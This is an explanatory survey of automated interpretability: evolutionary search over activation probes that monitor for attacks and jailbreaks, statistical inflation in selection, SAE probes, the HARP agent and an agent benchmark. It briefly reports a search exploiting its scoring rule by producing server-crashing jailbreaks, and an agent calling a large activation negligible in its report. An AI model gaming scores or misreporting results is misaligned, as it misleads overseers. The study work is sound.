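AlphaEvolve's version also learned how much each head should count. The best design at the end of the run multiplied each head's score by a learned gate, a positive number that can amplify or mute the score on a given token. It then took both the highest and the lowest value across the text, so strong evidence against an attack could count too. Two extra penalties on the weights discouraged large values and duplicate heads.

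The researchers' own preferred design computes an attention-weighted average within each rolling window of 10 tokens, using 10 heads, and takes the maximum over windows.

### What the search gained

Kramár and colleagues compared designs by a weighted average of nine error rates, measured on test data that differed from the training and validation data. A false alarm on ordinary traffic counts 10 times as much as a missed attack and 25 times as much as a false alarm on a harmless cybersecurity question. Jailbreaks, in the last column, are attack prompts altered to get past safeguards.

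| Design | Test error | Long harmless prompts flagged | Long attacks missed | Known jailbreaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 6.18% | 0.5% | 99.1% | 70.5% |
| MultiMax | 5.35% | 7.8% | 0.4% | 5.2% |
| Attention | 3.53% | 0.0% | 87.9% | 2.4% |
| Attention in rolling windows (selected by the researchers) | 2.64% | 1.2% | 3.0% | 2.4% |
| AlphaEvolve, end of run | 2.53% | 1.7% | 4.8% | 11.3% |
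| Attention, with long prompts in training | 2.38% | 1.2% | 1.3% | 3.3% |

The results on long prompts follow the pattern of the worked example. The mean and attention probes missed most long attacks, while MultiMax caught nearly all of them but flagged too many harmless prompts. The AlphaEvolve design and the selected design both performed nearly as well as the probe trained on long prompts, without requiring that training. The linear probe's 6.18% may be somewhat too high because of the trouble with training settings described above, but better settings would not stop the mean from diluting ten harmful tokens among a million.

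Kramár and colleagues report that the search closed about half of the test-error gap between the attention probe and the best possible probe. That figure appears to use the error weighting from the search. With the weighting in the table, the error fell from 3.53% to 2.53%, a 28% reduction. This is still a clear improvement, and the bootstrap analysis described below gave a probability above 0.96 that the AlphaEvolve design beats the attention probe.

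Detection of known jailbreaks got worse, however. The original attention probe missed 2.4% of them, the final AlphaEvolve design missed 11.3%, and an early design from the same run missed 42.3%. The search score did not include jailbreaks, so the search could favor designs that missed more of them. Part of the difference may come from a stricter threshold, since the AlphaEvolve design also flagged fewer short harmless prompts.

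The search also had a small advantage over the other designs, because its feedback included some long-context data that the researchers otherwise reserved for evaluation. They doubt that this mattered much, because the AlphaEvolve design also did well on public datasets with a different model, Gemma-2-9B. Its median AUROC there was 0.983, the same as that of the attention probe it started from. This result shows that the design works on other data and another model. But those datasets had no shift from short to long texts, so the result doesn't show whether access to evaluation data contributed to the gain on long prompts.

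### Why the two best short-context designs cannot be ranked

On test error alone, AlphaEvolve's design does better than the selected one, at 2.53% versus 2.64%. Each figure comes from a single trained probe, the best of 100 seeds on the validation data, and a different 100 seeds would have given a different figure. To estimate how much this matters, Kramár and colleagues used a bootstrap, repeatedly drawing 100 seeds at random from the ones they had trained, picking the best on validation data and noting its test error. The selected design beat AlphaEvolve's 51% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. This calculation covers only the variation between seeds. The limited size of the test set adds more uncertainty, and the researchers say that finding a single best design would take more seeds or more test data.

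The ranking also depends on how much a missed attack counts. An earlier version of the metric counted it one-fiftieth as much as a false alarm on ordinary traffic, instead of one-tenth. With thresholds chosen for that version, the selected design had an error of 0.88%, the plain attention probe 0.94% and AlphaEvolve's design 0.96%. The attention probe ranked ahead of AlphaEvolve's design even though, at its new threshold, it missed 92% of long attacks. The search can't determine how bad a missed attack is compared with a false alarm, so a person has to decide that before the search starts.

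### Seeds and noise

Trying 100 seeds reduced error much less than changing the probe's design. Choosing the seed that did best on validation data, instead of the median seed, lowered test error by an average of 0.8 percentage points across designs, but by only 0.3 points for the typical design, and it slightly raised test error for one design. Switching from the linear mean to the best alternative design lowered the median seed's error from 6.4% to 2.5%. Kramár and colleagues conclude that design deserves more effort than seeds, though they still recommend trying several seeds.

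They also found that the best seed on the test data was often much better than the one chosen using the validation data, and suggested that more representative validation data might close the gap. Some of the gap would remain even then, because the best of 100 results on any dataset is partly due to luck. Bajwa and Poesio avoided this problem for their attention probes by training three seeds and averaging the scores, which reduces the effect of a lucky seed.

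Noise is a bigger problem in a search loop, because a mediocre design that gets a lucky seed becomes an example for the next round. Kramár and colleagues think lucky seeds explain much of a large early drop in validation error during the AlphaEvolve run, and why the final designs improved less on test data than on validation data. They reduced the noise by training several seeds for each candidate. They also simulated a simplified search, in which every new design had a random true improvement and a random measurement error, to see whether to use more computing power on measurement.

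### Flaws in the scoring rule

A search can also exploit a mistake in the scoring rule. This happened when Kramár and colleagues used AlphaEvolve for a different task, improving the instructions for a language model that writes jailbreaks. Early runs sometimes produced jailbreaks so long that they crashed the servers running the target model. The scoring rule counted a missing response as a successful attack, so crashing a server raised the score. The researchers mitigated the problem by counting missing responses as failures. The optimised instructions eventually raised the success rate of a single attempt from 20% to 26%.

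No such exploit turned up in the probe search, but one is easy to imagine. If the scoring script skips examples on which a probe returns an error, a design that crashes on long prompts loses no points for them. A safer script counts every missing result as a mistake. Alfano and colleagues followed a similar rule when they compared probes with language models used as monitors. One of these models returned no score for 394 of 116,589 chunks, and they counted those chunks as unflagged instead of dropping them.

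Based on their experience, Kramár and colleagues suggest using this kind of search only for problems where success can be measured by one number or a few. They recommend starting with a short run and few parallel workers, and tracking some measures that the search does not optimise. If those measures lag behind the optimised score, the researchers look for the cause and fix the scoring environment before starting a longer run. Longer runs then tend to expose new computing bottlenecks. All this takes considerable human work, so the search saves less labour than one might expect from its 2,500 automatic designs.

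The prompts also need careful wording, because asking the model for unusual ideas increases variety but produces code that people find hard to check. One prompt asked for an idea that nobody else would think of and told the model to "Make it crazy with a capital C". Late in the run, the best programs contained comments about obscure ideas such as "Holographic Attention".

### How much the best score exaggerates

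Even with a sound scoring rule, the winner of a search looks better than it is. Suppose m candidate probes all have the same true accuracy a, and the search measures each on the same n examples. Each measured accuracy then differs from a by a random error with a standard deviation of about

σ = √(a(1 − a)/n)

The candidate with the highest measured accuracy is the one with the luckiest error. Let M be the largest of the m errors, and assume that each error is roughly normal. For any positive number t, the average of e^(tM) is at most the sum of the averages of e^(t × error) over all candidates, which is m·e^(t²σ²/2). Since e raised to the average of tM cannot exceed the average of e^(tM), taking logarithms and dividing by t gives

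average of M ≤ (ln m)/t + tσ²/2

The right-hand side is smallest when t = √(2 ln m)/σ, which gives

average of M ≤ σ√(2 ln m)

With a true accuracy of 80% and 500 examples, σ is √(0.8 × 0.2/500), or 1.8 percentage points. For 2,500 candidates, √(2 ln m) is about 3.96, so the winner can look up to 7.1 points better than it is. The researcher sees a probe with an accuracy of about 87%, although every candidate is right 80% of the time. Other cases with the same true accuracy look like this:

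| Candidates | Inflation with 500 examples, up to | Inflation with 5,000 examples, up to |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.8 points | 1.2 points |
| 100 | 5.4 points | 1.7 points |
| 648 | 6.4 points | 2.0 points |
| 2,500 | 7.1 points | 2.2 points |

Small sweeps are not safe either, since the upper limit for ten candidates is more than half the limit for 2,500. Adding examples helps more than testing fewer candidates, but each error rate benefits only from the examples used to calculate it. The validation data of Kramár and colleagues contained 8,283 short harmless prompts but only 483 short attacks, so their estimates of missed attacks were much noisier than their estimates of false alarms.

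The inflation comes close to the limit only if the candidates' errors are independent, in which case it averages about 6.3 points for 2,500 candidates. Real candidates share training data and are tested on the same examples, so their scores tend to be too high or too low together. If their errors have a correlation of ρ, the inflation is multiplied by √(1 − ρ), so a correlation of 0.75 halves it. Inflation is also smaller when some candidates really are better, because part of the winner's lead is then real.

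A search loop can do worse than the formula predicts. The derivation assumes that the candidates do not depend on the examples used to score them, as in a sweep over a fixed list. AlphaEvolve creates new designs from those that have already scored well, so its designs can gradually overfit the validation data.

The remedy is a test set that isn't used to train the probe, choose it or set its threshold. The search chooses a probe using validation data, and the researcher then scores only that probe on the test set. In the example, its expected test accuracy is 80%, with a 95% margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points for 500 examples. If a disappointing test score leads the researcher to change the search and run it again, the test set has become validation data, and the researcher needs a new test set for the next chosen probe.

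McKenzie and colleagues followed this order when they chose between probe designs. Attention probes had the highest average AUROC on their development data, so they used them for their remaining experiments, even though softmax probes were slightly better on the test data. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* describes a similar procedure for layers. For each training dataset, the researchers picked the best of 80 layers by AUROC on one dataset, then tested the six winners further. They also compared their probes with random directions at the same layer, which show how well a direction can score without training.

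### Do SAE probes improve the pool?

Kantamneni and colleagues used automatic selection to test whether sparse autoencoders (SAEs) improve probes. A probe built on a few relevant SAE features might overfit less than one built on thousands of raw activation entries, and in 2024 Bricken and colleagues had reported a slight advantage for such probes on one dataset. Kantamneni and colleagues collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as identifying front-page headlines and checking whether one sentence follows from another, and ran them mostly on Gemma-2-9B.

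The "quiver of arrows" method measures what a researcher would gain from having SAE probes available. For each task, software trained five kinds of ordinary probe on the last token's activation: logistic regression, logistic regression on a compressed activation, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network. Each kind had 10 settings to choose from. The software picked the probe with the best validation AUROC and recorded its AUROC on separate test data, so a lucky validation score could not inflate the result. It then repeated this with SAE probes added to the pool. Each SAE probe was a logistic regression on the 16 or 128 features whose average strengths differed most between the two classes.

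With plenty of balanced training data, adding SAE probes to the pool slightly lowered the average test result, and an SAE probe was selected for 14 of the 113 tasks. This happened even though the researchers had given SAEs a small advantage by using test results to decide which ones to include. The formula for inflation suggests why adding options can hurt. A larger pool gives more chances for a lucky validation score, and if the new probes are no better on average, some will displace better ones.

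They expected SAE probes to be more useful under difficult conditions, so they also tried training sets with as few as two examples and sets with very uneven classes. Software chose SAE probes for up to 40 tasks in these conditions, but average performance still did not improve. When they deliberately corrupted some training labels, the validation labels were wrong too, so they could no longer use validation to identify the best probe. Instead, they compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression and again found no benefit.

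They also compared the probes directly under distribution shift, and SAE probes often did worse. In one task, a single SAE feature detected the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 after translation into French, because it did not respond to the French phrase at all.

How often SAE probes won depended heavily on which probes they were compared with. Using only the last token, SAE probes beat ordinary probes on 2.2% of datasets. When the researchers gave SAE probes access to every token, by taking each feature's maximum across the text, they won on 19.6% of a sample of 60 datasets, but the ordinary probes were still limited to the last token. When the researchers added attention probes, which can also use the whole text, to the competing probes, the SAE win rate fell to 8.7%. Without that last comparison, they could have credited SAEs with an advantage that came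 largely from reading more tokens.

SAE probes did show one possible strength, which is resistance to wrong labels in the training data. A majority vote of three language models rejected 25% of the labels in a sample from CoLA, a standard collection of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. Probes trained on the original labels had about the same accuracy on the corrected labels, whether or not they used an SAE. But on the mislabelled sentences, a single SAE feature was right more often than logistic regression, perhaps because one feature has little capacity to learn the mistakes.

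*Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025) is more favourable to SAE probes. It recommends them over probes on raw activations when computing power is limited during monitoring. The two studies used different tasks and baselines, so neither settles which kind of probe is better for a new concept. An SAE probe is worth adding to a sweep if a suitable SAE already exists and the ordinary probes can read the same tokens and get as much tuning.

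## Having an agent propose and test what a model represents

A sweep or a search loop needs labelled examples to start, because the labels determine which probe scores best, but a research agent can start with less. In HARP, Balasubramanian and Feizi's system, the agent receives a target activation without the text it came from and has to work out which concepts the activation contains. *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) gives agents the name of a concept but leaves every experiment to them.

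Without labels, the agent can't use an accuracy score to check its hypothesis. It has to design its own tests and interpret the results correctly, and a person or a judge model has to assess its answer afterwards.

### Searching by similarity

Balasubramanian and Feizi built the database that the agent searches by running Gemma-2-9B over about 3,900 documents from The Pile, a public collection of web pages, code, papers and other text. They stored each token's activation at one layer along with the surrounding words, which produced the 26 million pairs.

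Raw activations work badly for this kind of search because they share large components that have little to do with content. The system therefore subtracts the database's average activation from every vector. When it searches, it also ignores the ten directions along which the stored activations vary most. The agent can exclude matches on punctuation and words like "the", which would otherwise take the place of more informative matches in the results.

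To discover concepts, the agent repeats five steps.

1. It retrieves about ten stored activations similar to the target, along with their text.
2. It looks for a theme that several of the passages share, such as music.
3. It builds a direction for that theme.
4. It removes the direction from the target.
5. It searches again with what remains. If the theme has disappeared from the results, the agent accepts the concept and looks for another. If not, it tries different examples, or replaces the single direction with three to five directions fitted to 15–25 passages.

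### Difference of means and projection

The direction in step 3 is a difference of means,

u = (m₊ − m₋)/‖m₊ − m₋‖

where m₊ is the average activation of passages with the theme and m₋ the average of passages without it. Dividing by the length gives u a length of 1. If the agent has no suitable negatives, it sets m₋ to zero, which stands for the average activation because the system has already subtracted that average. With two positive examples, (5, 3) and (3, 3), and m₋ = (0, 0), the average m₊ is (4, 3), its length is 5, and u is (0.8, 0.6).

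Step 4 is a projection. The product u·a measures how far the target a extends along u, and subtracting that part leaves the residual

a′ = a − (u·a)u

For a = (3, 4), u·a is 0.8 × 3 + 0.6 × 4 = 4.8. The part along u is 4.8 × (0.8, 0.6) = (3.84, 2.88), so the residual is (−0.84, 1.12). Its dot product with u is −0.672 + 0.672 = 0, so no part along u remains. The length has fallen from 5 to 1.4.

After several rounds, the agent has multiple directions to remove. These usually overlap, so removing them one at a time can bring an earlier one back. Suppose the target is (3, 4, 2), the direction for songs is (1, 0, 0) and the direction for artists is (0.6, 0.8, 0). Removing songs leaves (0, 4, 2). Removing artists from that leaves (−1.92, 1.44, 2), which again has a component along the songs direction. HARP avoids this by returning to the original target each time and subtracting the combination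 of all accepted directions that best fits it. In this example, that leaves (0, 0, 2), which has no component along either direction.

### What the removal test can show

If removing a direction makes a theme disappear from the search results, the direction has captured something that the retrieved activations share. The test doesn't show whether the agent named the direction correctly. If the agent calls a direction "music" when the passages actually share a list-like layout, removing the direction will still clear them from the results.

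The agent can also return concepts that fail the test. It is instructed to return a fixed number of concepts, and to keep its best version and move on if repeated attempts to remove a theme fail. Anyone using the output should therefore check the log to see which concepts passed.

Another weakness is that several of the closest passages may come from a single document. The instructions warn about this and suggest skipping a theme that comes from one document or describing it more broadly, for example as "regional industrial history" instead of the textile mills of one Welsh town.

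### HARP's results on four tasks

Balasubramanian and Feizi compared HARP with two methods that require training. The first used an SAE and gave the labels of its most relevant active features to a language model, which produced the answer. The second was an activation oracle, a language model fine-tuned to answer questions about an activation inserted into its input. HARP's agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small and now fairly old model.

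The first task, open-ended discovery, used 200 summaries of US Congressional bills and 200 Wikipedia passages. The researchers averaged the activations over each text and asked each method for five concepts. The judge model, GPT-5-mini, read the text and rated from 0 to 5 how important each concept was and how well the list covered the content. HARP scored highest on both measures, with reported coverage gains of 1.6 to 1.9 times. Among the oracle's concepts after the first, 24% on bills and 31% on Wikipedia duplicated an earlier one.

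The judge's instructions may have favoured HARP. They require low scores for general descriptions, and one of their examples, "phrases related to legal definitions", reads like a typical SAE label. HARP also came first when the judge compared the concepts with human annotations, so these instructions are unlikely to fully explain its results. But HARP's prompt included sample concepts such as "Law and Crime" and "Castles" and asked for others like them, which could have helped it match the annotations.

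On the other three tasks, the researchers told the agent what to look for. To detect a named concept, the agent wrote 25 pairs of sentences that differed only in that concept, such as "The doctor said she would call back" and the same sentence with "he". The difference of means over these pairs became the probe. The researchers tested ten concepts, then steered with the same directions. Finally, they tried to recover what fine-tuned models were hiding, either one of 20 secret words or the user's assumed gender.

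| Task | HARP | Activation oracle | SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting a concept, all negatives (AUROC) | 0.892 | 0.877 | 0.704 |
| Detecting a concept, hard negatives only (AUROC) | 0.856 | 0.756 | 0.693 |
| Steering, judged quality (0 to 2) | 0.20 | not applicable | 0.02 |
| Guessing the secret word | 73% | 80% | 51% |
| Guessing the assumed gender | 94% | 91% | 72% |

HARP's clearest advantage over the oracle is on hard negatives, although the test set contains only 48 of them across the ten concepts. The steering result is less impressive than the tenfold difference suggests, because HARP scored only 0.20 out of 2 on a measure that combines relevance to the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. HARP's directions often introduced the concept, but at strengths of 200 and above the model stopped following instructions and writing fluently.

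HARP had the highest score on gender, but the oracle scored higher on secret words, even though the abstract lists the recovery of secrets among the tasks on which HARP does best. The researchers give no error bars, but they can be estimated by treating the guesses as independent. The 7-point gap on secret words, with 200 guesses per method, is then about 1.7 times its standard error, and the 3-point gap on gender, with about 400 prompts, is about 1.6 times its standard error. Neither result firmly establishes which method is better.

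In the secret-word task, the agent searched only once and named the most common theme, so the task didn't test whether it could revise a hypothesis. Balasubramanian and Feizi take the 73% as evidence that the oracle succeeds largely by retrieval. That is plausible, but two methods can reach similar scores in different ways.

### When the database lacks the subject

HARP can only describe an activation in terms of passages in its database. The first version of the database contained few legal documents, and the agent found no stored activation close to the subject matter of the congressional bills. Balasubramanian and Feizi added a small set of legal documents, none from the test set, and performance recovered without the retraining that an SAE or an oracle would have needed.

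The repair was easy because the researchers knew the test texts were bills. An agent investigating an unknown activation would still receive the ten nearest passages and could find a theme in them, with no direct sign that a better match was missing. One precaution is to include some activations from known texts in the domain of interest and check whether the agent describes them correctly.

The repair also affects the comparison, because HARP's final score on bills comes from a database that the researchers extended after seeing it fail on bills, while the SAE and the oracle stayed the same. Being easy to extend is an advantage of HARP, but the result is weaker evidence of how the three methods would compare on a subject that nobody had prepared for.

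### A benchmark for choosing experiments

HARP uses one fixed agent, so it can't show how much the choice of agent matters. Tan and colleagues compared ten agents, each a language model working in a coding environment. Their benchmark has 20 tasks covering 17 concepts, including Portuguese, job postings and weather forecasts. In each task, the agent must search the 131,072 features of a layer 9 or layer 20 SAE for Gemma-2-9B-IT and find the one that best represents the concept.

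The agent can submit up to 64 texts of its own at a time and ask either which features respond most or how strongly particular features respond. It decides what to write, which candidate features to compare and when to stop. Tan and colleagues then score the chosen feature on texts the agent has not seen.

They compare it with a reference feature they call Expert. For some tasks, this feature came from Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of SAE features. For the rest, they searched for one using 12 texts and checked the candidates on another 20.

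The rank score measures how prominent the feature is. For each text containing the concept, the researchers sort all 131,072 features by activation. If the chosen feature has an average position of r and Expert has an average position of r(E), the score is

Rank = 100 × 2r(E) / [r + r(E)]

A feature as prominent as Expert scores 100, and the maximum is just under 200. The selectivity score measures how well the feature separates texts with the concept from hard negatives and unrelated texts:

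Selectivity = 100 × max(0, 2 × AUROC − 1)

For the steering score, the researchers add the feature's direction while the model answers 20 ordinary requests. GPT-4o rates from 0 to 4 how strongly the concept appears. T is the average rating with steering, T(0) the rating without it and T(R) the rating with a random direction of the same length:

Steering = 100 × max(0, T − max[T(0), T(R)]) / 4

The overall score is the average of the three, so a feature that detects and steers well can still score low overall if its rank score is low. In one run on Portuguese, GPT-5.6 Sol chose a feature with an average position of 642.6, compared with 13 for Expert's feature. GPT-5.6 Sol's rank score was therefore 100 × 26/655.6, or 3.97. Its selectivity was 100 and its steering score was 88.75, for an overall score of 64.2. Expert scored 95.0 overall, despite a lower steering score of 85.

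### How ten agents scored

Each agent worked through all 20 tasks three times, for a total of 600 investigations.

| Agent | Overall | Rank | Selectivity | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert reference | 85.56 | 100.00 | 98.92 | 57.75 |
| Kimi K3 | 65.82 | 74.30 | 92.91 | 30.26 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 65.41 | 75.35 | 91.89 | 28.99 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 65.04 | 73.45 | 92.01 | 29.66 |
| Grok 4.6 | 62.93 | 67.21 | 90.11 | 31.47 |
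| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62.57 | 70.25 | 90.90 | 26.55 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 59.57 | 69.49 | 86.78 | 22.43 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57.28 | 51.65 | 90.03 | 30.16 |
| GPT-5.5 | 54.34 | 55.63 | 84.19 | 23.19 |
| GLM-5.2 | 52.27 | 47.66 | 84.85 | 24.28 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 50.27 | 46.92 | 83.36 | 20.54 |

The top three scores differ by less than a point, but Kimi K3's and Claude Sonnet 5's scores varied by about two points between runs, so the order of the top three means little. The best agents came within about 6 points of Expert on selectivity but reached only a little over half its steering score.

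Part of the selectivity gap comes from how the benchmark was built. Tan and colleagues checked Expert candidates on the same 20 texts they used for evaluation, so they chose Expert partly for doing well on those texts. The agents had no access to them.

Searching more did not reliably help. Gemini 3.8 Flash made the most retrieval requests, 7.2 per task, but came sixth, while Kimi K3 came first with 1.7. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 chose the Expert feature about equally often, in 25 and 24 of 60 investigations. When they missed it, Opus 5 had usually tested it and then chosen another feature (27 times), while Sonnet 5 had more often left it untested even though it was in the search results (21 times). Since the features are public, an agent may have recognised some from its training data.

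### Misread measurements

Designing a good test and reading its result are separate skills, and an agent can have one without the other. In one investigation of Portuguese, Opus 5 wrote a short passage about buying bread, along with Spanish and English translations. This is a sound test, because the topic stays the same and only the language changes. Kimi K3 did much the same with a passage about a market. These are the activations of the features they eventually chose:

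| Text | Opus 5's feature | Kimi K3's feature |
|---|---|---|
| Portuguese passage | 3.81 | 26.33 |
| Spanish translation | 1.19 | 1.80 |
| English translation | 4.50 | 0.00 |

Opus 5 submitted a feature that responded more strongly to English than to Portuguese, which should have ruled it out. In the evaluation texts, the feature didn't respond to two of the eight Portuguese sentences, and steering with it never produced Portuguese. Its overall score was 13.9. Kimi K3 had found the Expert feature.

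When asked to find a feature for clinical symptoms, GLM-5.2 chose one that tracked the format of patient records. It first eliminated three other candidates for good reasons. One also responded to hospital administration and drug chemistry, another missed a sore throat, and the third responded more to a customer's complaint about a damaged product than to real symptoms. GLM-5.2 then tested the remaining feature on the medical history of a 55-year-old accountant, which had the format of a patient record but mentioned no symptoms. The activation was 70.25, but the agent called this negligible in its report and chose the feature anyway.

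Steering exposed the mistake. When asked to introduce itself in two sentences, the steered model described itself as a 32-year-old man with high blood pressure and diabetes, then started a list headed "Key findings".

Agents can also get this right. While looking for a feature for cats, Opus 5 found a candidate with an activation of 32.92 on a sentence about a cat. It then tested the candidate on "Copycat killer", which gave 44.00, and "Catalytic converter", which gave 24.54, showing that the candidate was detecting the letters "cat". Opus 5 chose Expert instead, which scored 30.96 on the cat sentence, 1.27 on "Copycat killer" and 0 on "Catalytic converter".

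In both failures, a person or a script could have caught the error by comparing the controls with the positives in the results the agent already had.

### Correlated directions and causal ones

HARP and SAEScientist-Bench both suggest that agents are fairly good at finding directions that correlate with a concept. The evidence that they can find causal directions is weaker. HARP's search loop uses only stored activations, and its steering scores were low. In SAEScientist-Bench, the agents could measure activations but couldn't steer, so they had to choose a feature without trying the intervention it would be scored on. Their low steering scores show that activations are a poor guide to steering, but not how well the agents would do if they could test features by steering.

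Selectivity and steering can differ widely, so high selectivity does not guarantee a strong steering effect. For real-estate listings, the Expert feature separated the evaluation texts perfectly but had a steering score of only 39. A feature that several agents preferred had a lower AUROC, 0.917, but a steering score of 90. However, the steering score does not penalise damaged text, and about a third of that feature's steered outputs were broken or unusably repetitive. On Portuguese, the two measures mostly agreed. The three features that failed to steer also had poor selectivity, roughly 40 to 46 out of 100 by the published activations, which suggests that low selectivity is a useful warning.

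Agents did much worse at steering when they missed the Expert feature. On the 13 tasks where every agent missed it at least once, the features they chose instead had average steering effects equivalent to scores of 10 to 20. Between 21% and 32% of the outputs were degenerate.

Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, give a mathematical reason for the gap. Suppose two entries of an activation are always equal in natural text, and the model's output depends only on the second. A probe that reads the first entry will predict the output perfectly, but adding to that entry while the model runs will not affect the output. Natural text cannot show which entry the output depends on, because the two never differ in it. More generally, correlations in observed data cannot determine the effect of an intervention that moves activations in a direction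 the data do not cover.

The model's gradient supplies the missing information. If g is the gradient of the output with respect to the activation, adding a small vector v to the activation changes the output by about v·g. One backward pass gives g for a prompt. Guo and colleagues tested this on GPT-2, two sizes of Gemma 2 and Llama-3.1-8B. For features selected by correlation, the effect predicted by a linear probe was typically 20 to 35 times the gradient's estimate. Small steering experiments on another set of features agreed closely with the gradient.

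They also switched off single features. The gradient predicted the direction of the change in 91–97% of cases, and the probe in 17–35%. The probe scored low partly because it often predicted no change, which counted as wrong. When they steered at five times a feature's highest observed activation, the gradient estimate was off by more than half for most features. An agent could use gradients to shortlist candidates with little compute, but it would still need to test those candidates at the strength it intends to use.

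### Agents with more tools

Other agents from 2026 differ in how much they rely on interventions. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, describe one that starts from a request such as "find features selective for Spanish text". It collects groups of prompts and tests whether each SAE feature activates differently between them. With 131,072 features and a 5% significance level, about 6,550 would pass by chance even if none were related to the concept. The agent therefore uses a correction that limits the expected share of false discoveries, discards small differences, and has a judge model screen the rest, which leaves 0.2–4.0% of the initial candidates. Steering is optional and by default does not affect how the agent ranks its explanations, so the search mainly finds correlations.

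The agent in Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), *From Input to Output*, routinely uses interventions. It refines written explanations of what activates a feature and, separately, of which words the feature promotes when amplified. The two explanations differed in meaning for 70.7% of the 215 Gemma-2-2B features for which both had passed their tests. One feature responds to the word "tourism" but promotes destinations such as Malibu and Kauai, and another responds to "progress" but promotes British forms such as "whilst". A name based only on activations would misdescribe what steering with these features does. Selecting features using both explanations also improved steering by 23% over using all the features, averaged over different numbers of features kept.

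Two systems address the misreading of results more directly. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026), an agent called HYVE studies individual components of a model. Before each intervention, it writes down which results would support or refute its hypothesis. If the hypothesis is refuted, the agent has to propose another. A criterion set in advance would make it harder to dismiss an activation of 70.25 as negligible, although the same agent still sets the criterion and judges the outcome. *Mechanist* (2026) instead assigns verification to a separate agent. If the findings fail its checks, GPT-5.4 reviews them independently before the system revises the hypothesis or the experiment.

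### How far the results depend on Gemma 2

HARP and SAEScientist-Bench both studied versions of Gemma-2-9B and used Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for that model family, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between studies of unrelated models would be. Guo and colleagues also found the gap between correlation and causation in GPT-2 and Llama 3.1, but their study did not involve agents, so it cannot show whether an agent would search those models equally well.

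There is some evidence that an agent's methods transfer from one model to another. Liu and colleagues saved the strategies that had worked on Gemma 2 as reusable instructions and gave them to the agent when it explained features in a small Qwen3 model. The agent's score for explaining what activates a feature rose from 75.3% to 80.5%, and its score for explaining what the feature promotes rose from 41.7% to 49.0%. Both remained well below its scores on Gemma 2, which were 91.4% and 66.7%.

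Scores may also depend on the language model that runs the agent. In SAEScientist-Bench, they had a rank correlation of 0.80 with a broad index of model performance. Stronger models have come out since and will probably score higher on selectivity. Improving steering scores may depend more on letting the agent test its candidates by steering.

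## Writing explanations of probes and features automatically

A sweep or an agent can find a direction that scores well, but people need a description of what it detects before they can rely on it. An SAE with 131,072 features has too many to describe by hand. The usual solution is a one-shot analysis, in which software collects texts that strongly activate the direction and a language model describes what they have in common. A judge model then uses the description to predict how the direction responds to test texts, and the accuracy of these predictions is the description's score.

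Automatic explanation works for both SAE features and probes, with a few differences. A feature is inactive on most tokens, so the texts that activate it form a clear set, but a probe scores every token, so the researcher has to choose a threshold above which a text counts as activating. A probe also already has a label from its training data. The researcher can check whether the probe matches this label by having a model describe the probe's top-scoring texts without seeing the label. If a probe for legal advice gets the description "long messages with a lot of background", the probe may have learned to detect length instead.

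### Explain, simulate, correlate

The method became widely known through Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. They applied it to neurons, the individual units inside a model's feed-forward blocks. OpenAI's GPT-4 read texts that activated a neuron, along with the activation on each token, and wrote a short explanation. It then simulated the neuron, using only the explanation to predict the activation on each token of a text. The explanation's score is the correlation between the true activations a(i) and the simulated ones s(i):

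r = Σ [a(i) − ā][s(i) − s̄] / √(Σ [a(i) − ā]² × Σ [s(i) − s̄]²)

ā and s̄ are the averages of the true and simulated activations. Suppose the explanation is "words for weather" and the text has four tokens, "We expect snow tonight". The true activations are (0, 0, 8, 1) and the simulated ones are (0, 1, 9, 0), so ā is 2.25 and s̄ is 2.5. The numerator is 49.5 and the denominator is √(44.75 × 57), or about 50.5, so the score is 0.98.

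The one strong activation on "snow" accounts for most of this score, and the small errors on "expect" and "tonight" barely affect it. A false activation as large as the true one would lower the score much more. For example, simulated activations of (8, 0, 8, 0) would score only 0.52.

OpenAI published GPT-4's explanations for all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2. Just over 1,000 of them, about 0.3%, scored at least 0.8, and the great majority scored poorly. The explanations were also worse than human ones, although they improved when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples and revised its explanations based on the neurons' responses to them.

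Even a high score mainly reflected how well an explanation fit the texts that activated a neuron most strongly. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues used a stricter test, which required a neuron to respond to every text that fit its explanation and to no others. They also intervened on the neurons to test whether the neurons had the causal role that the explanations implied. Even the explanations in which GPT-4 was most confident had high error rates, and the neurons had little or no causal effect.

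### Detection scoring

SAE features are active on so few tokens that whether a feature is active often matters more than how strongly. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, therefore treat an explanation as a classifier. Their software, Delphi, from the research group EleutherAI, is now a common baseline for this work.

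In detection scoring, a judge model reads the explanation and a set of texts, some of which activate the feature, and predicts which ones do. If it accepts 90 of 100 activating texts and 20 of 100 others, it classifies 170 of 200 correctly, and the explanation scores 85%. Fuzzing is a similar test for tokens. Software marks tokens in each text, sometimes the wrong ones, and the judge decides whether the marks fit the explanation. An explanation that names the right words but the wrong context can do well on fuzzing and badly on detection, so Paulo and colleagues recommend using more than one score.

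People also rated how well 81 explanations fitted the texts. The rank correlation with these ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. Detection therefore matches human ratings about as well as simulation does, using less than a fifth of the compute. None of the three methods matches human ratings closely enough to settle whether a particular explanation is right.

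### Explanations that are too narrow or too broad

Delphi gives the explaining model 40 activating excerpts of 32 tokens each. If all the excerpts come from a feature's strongest activations, the explanation tends to be concise and specific but to miss the weaker activations. Sampling evenly across all strengths covers more of the feature's behaviour, but the explanation can become too vague to mean much. Explanations from the wider samples scored better on average.

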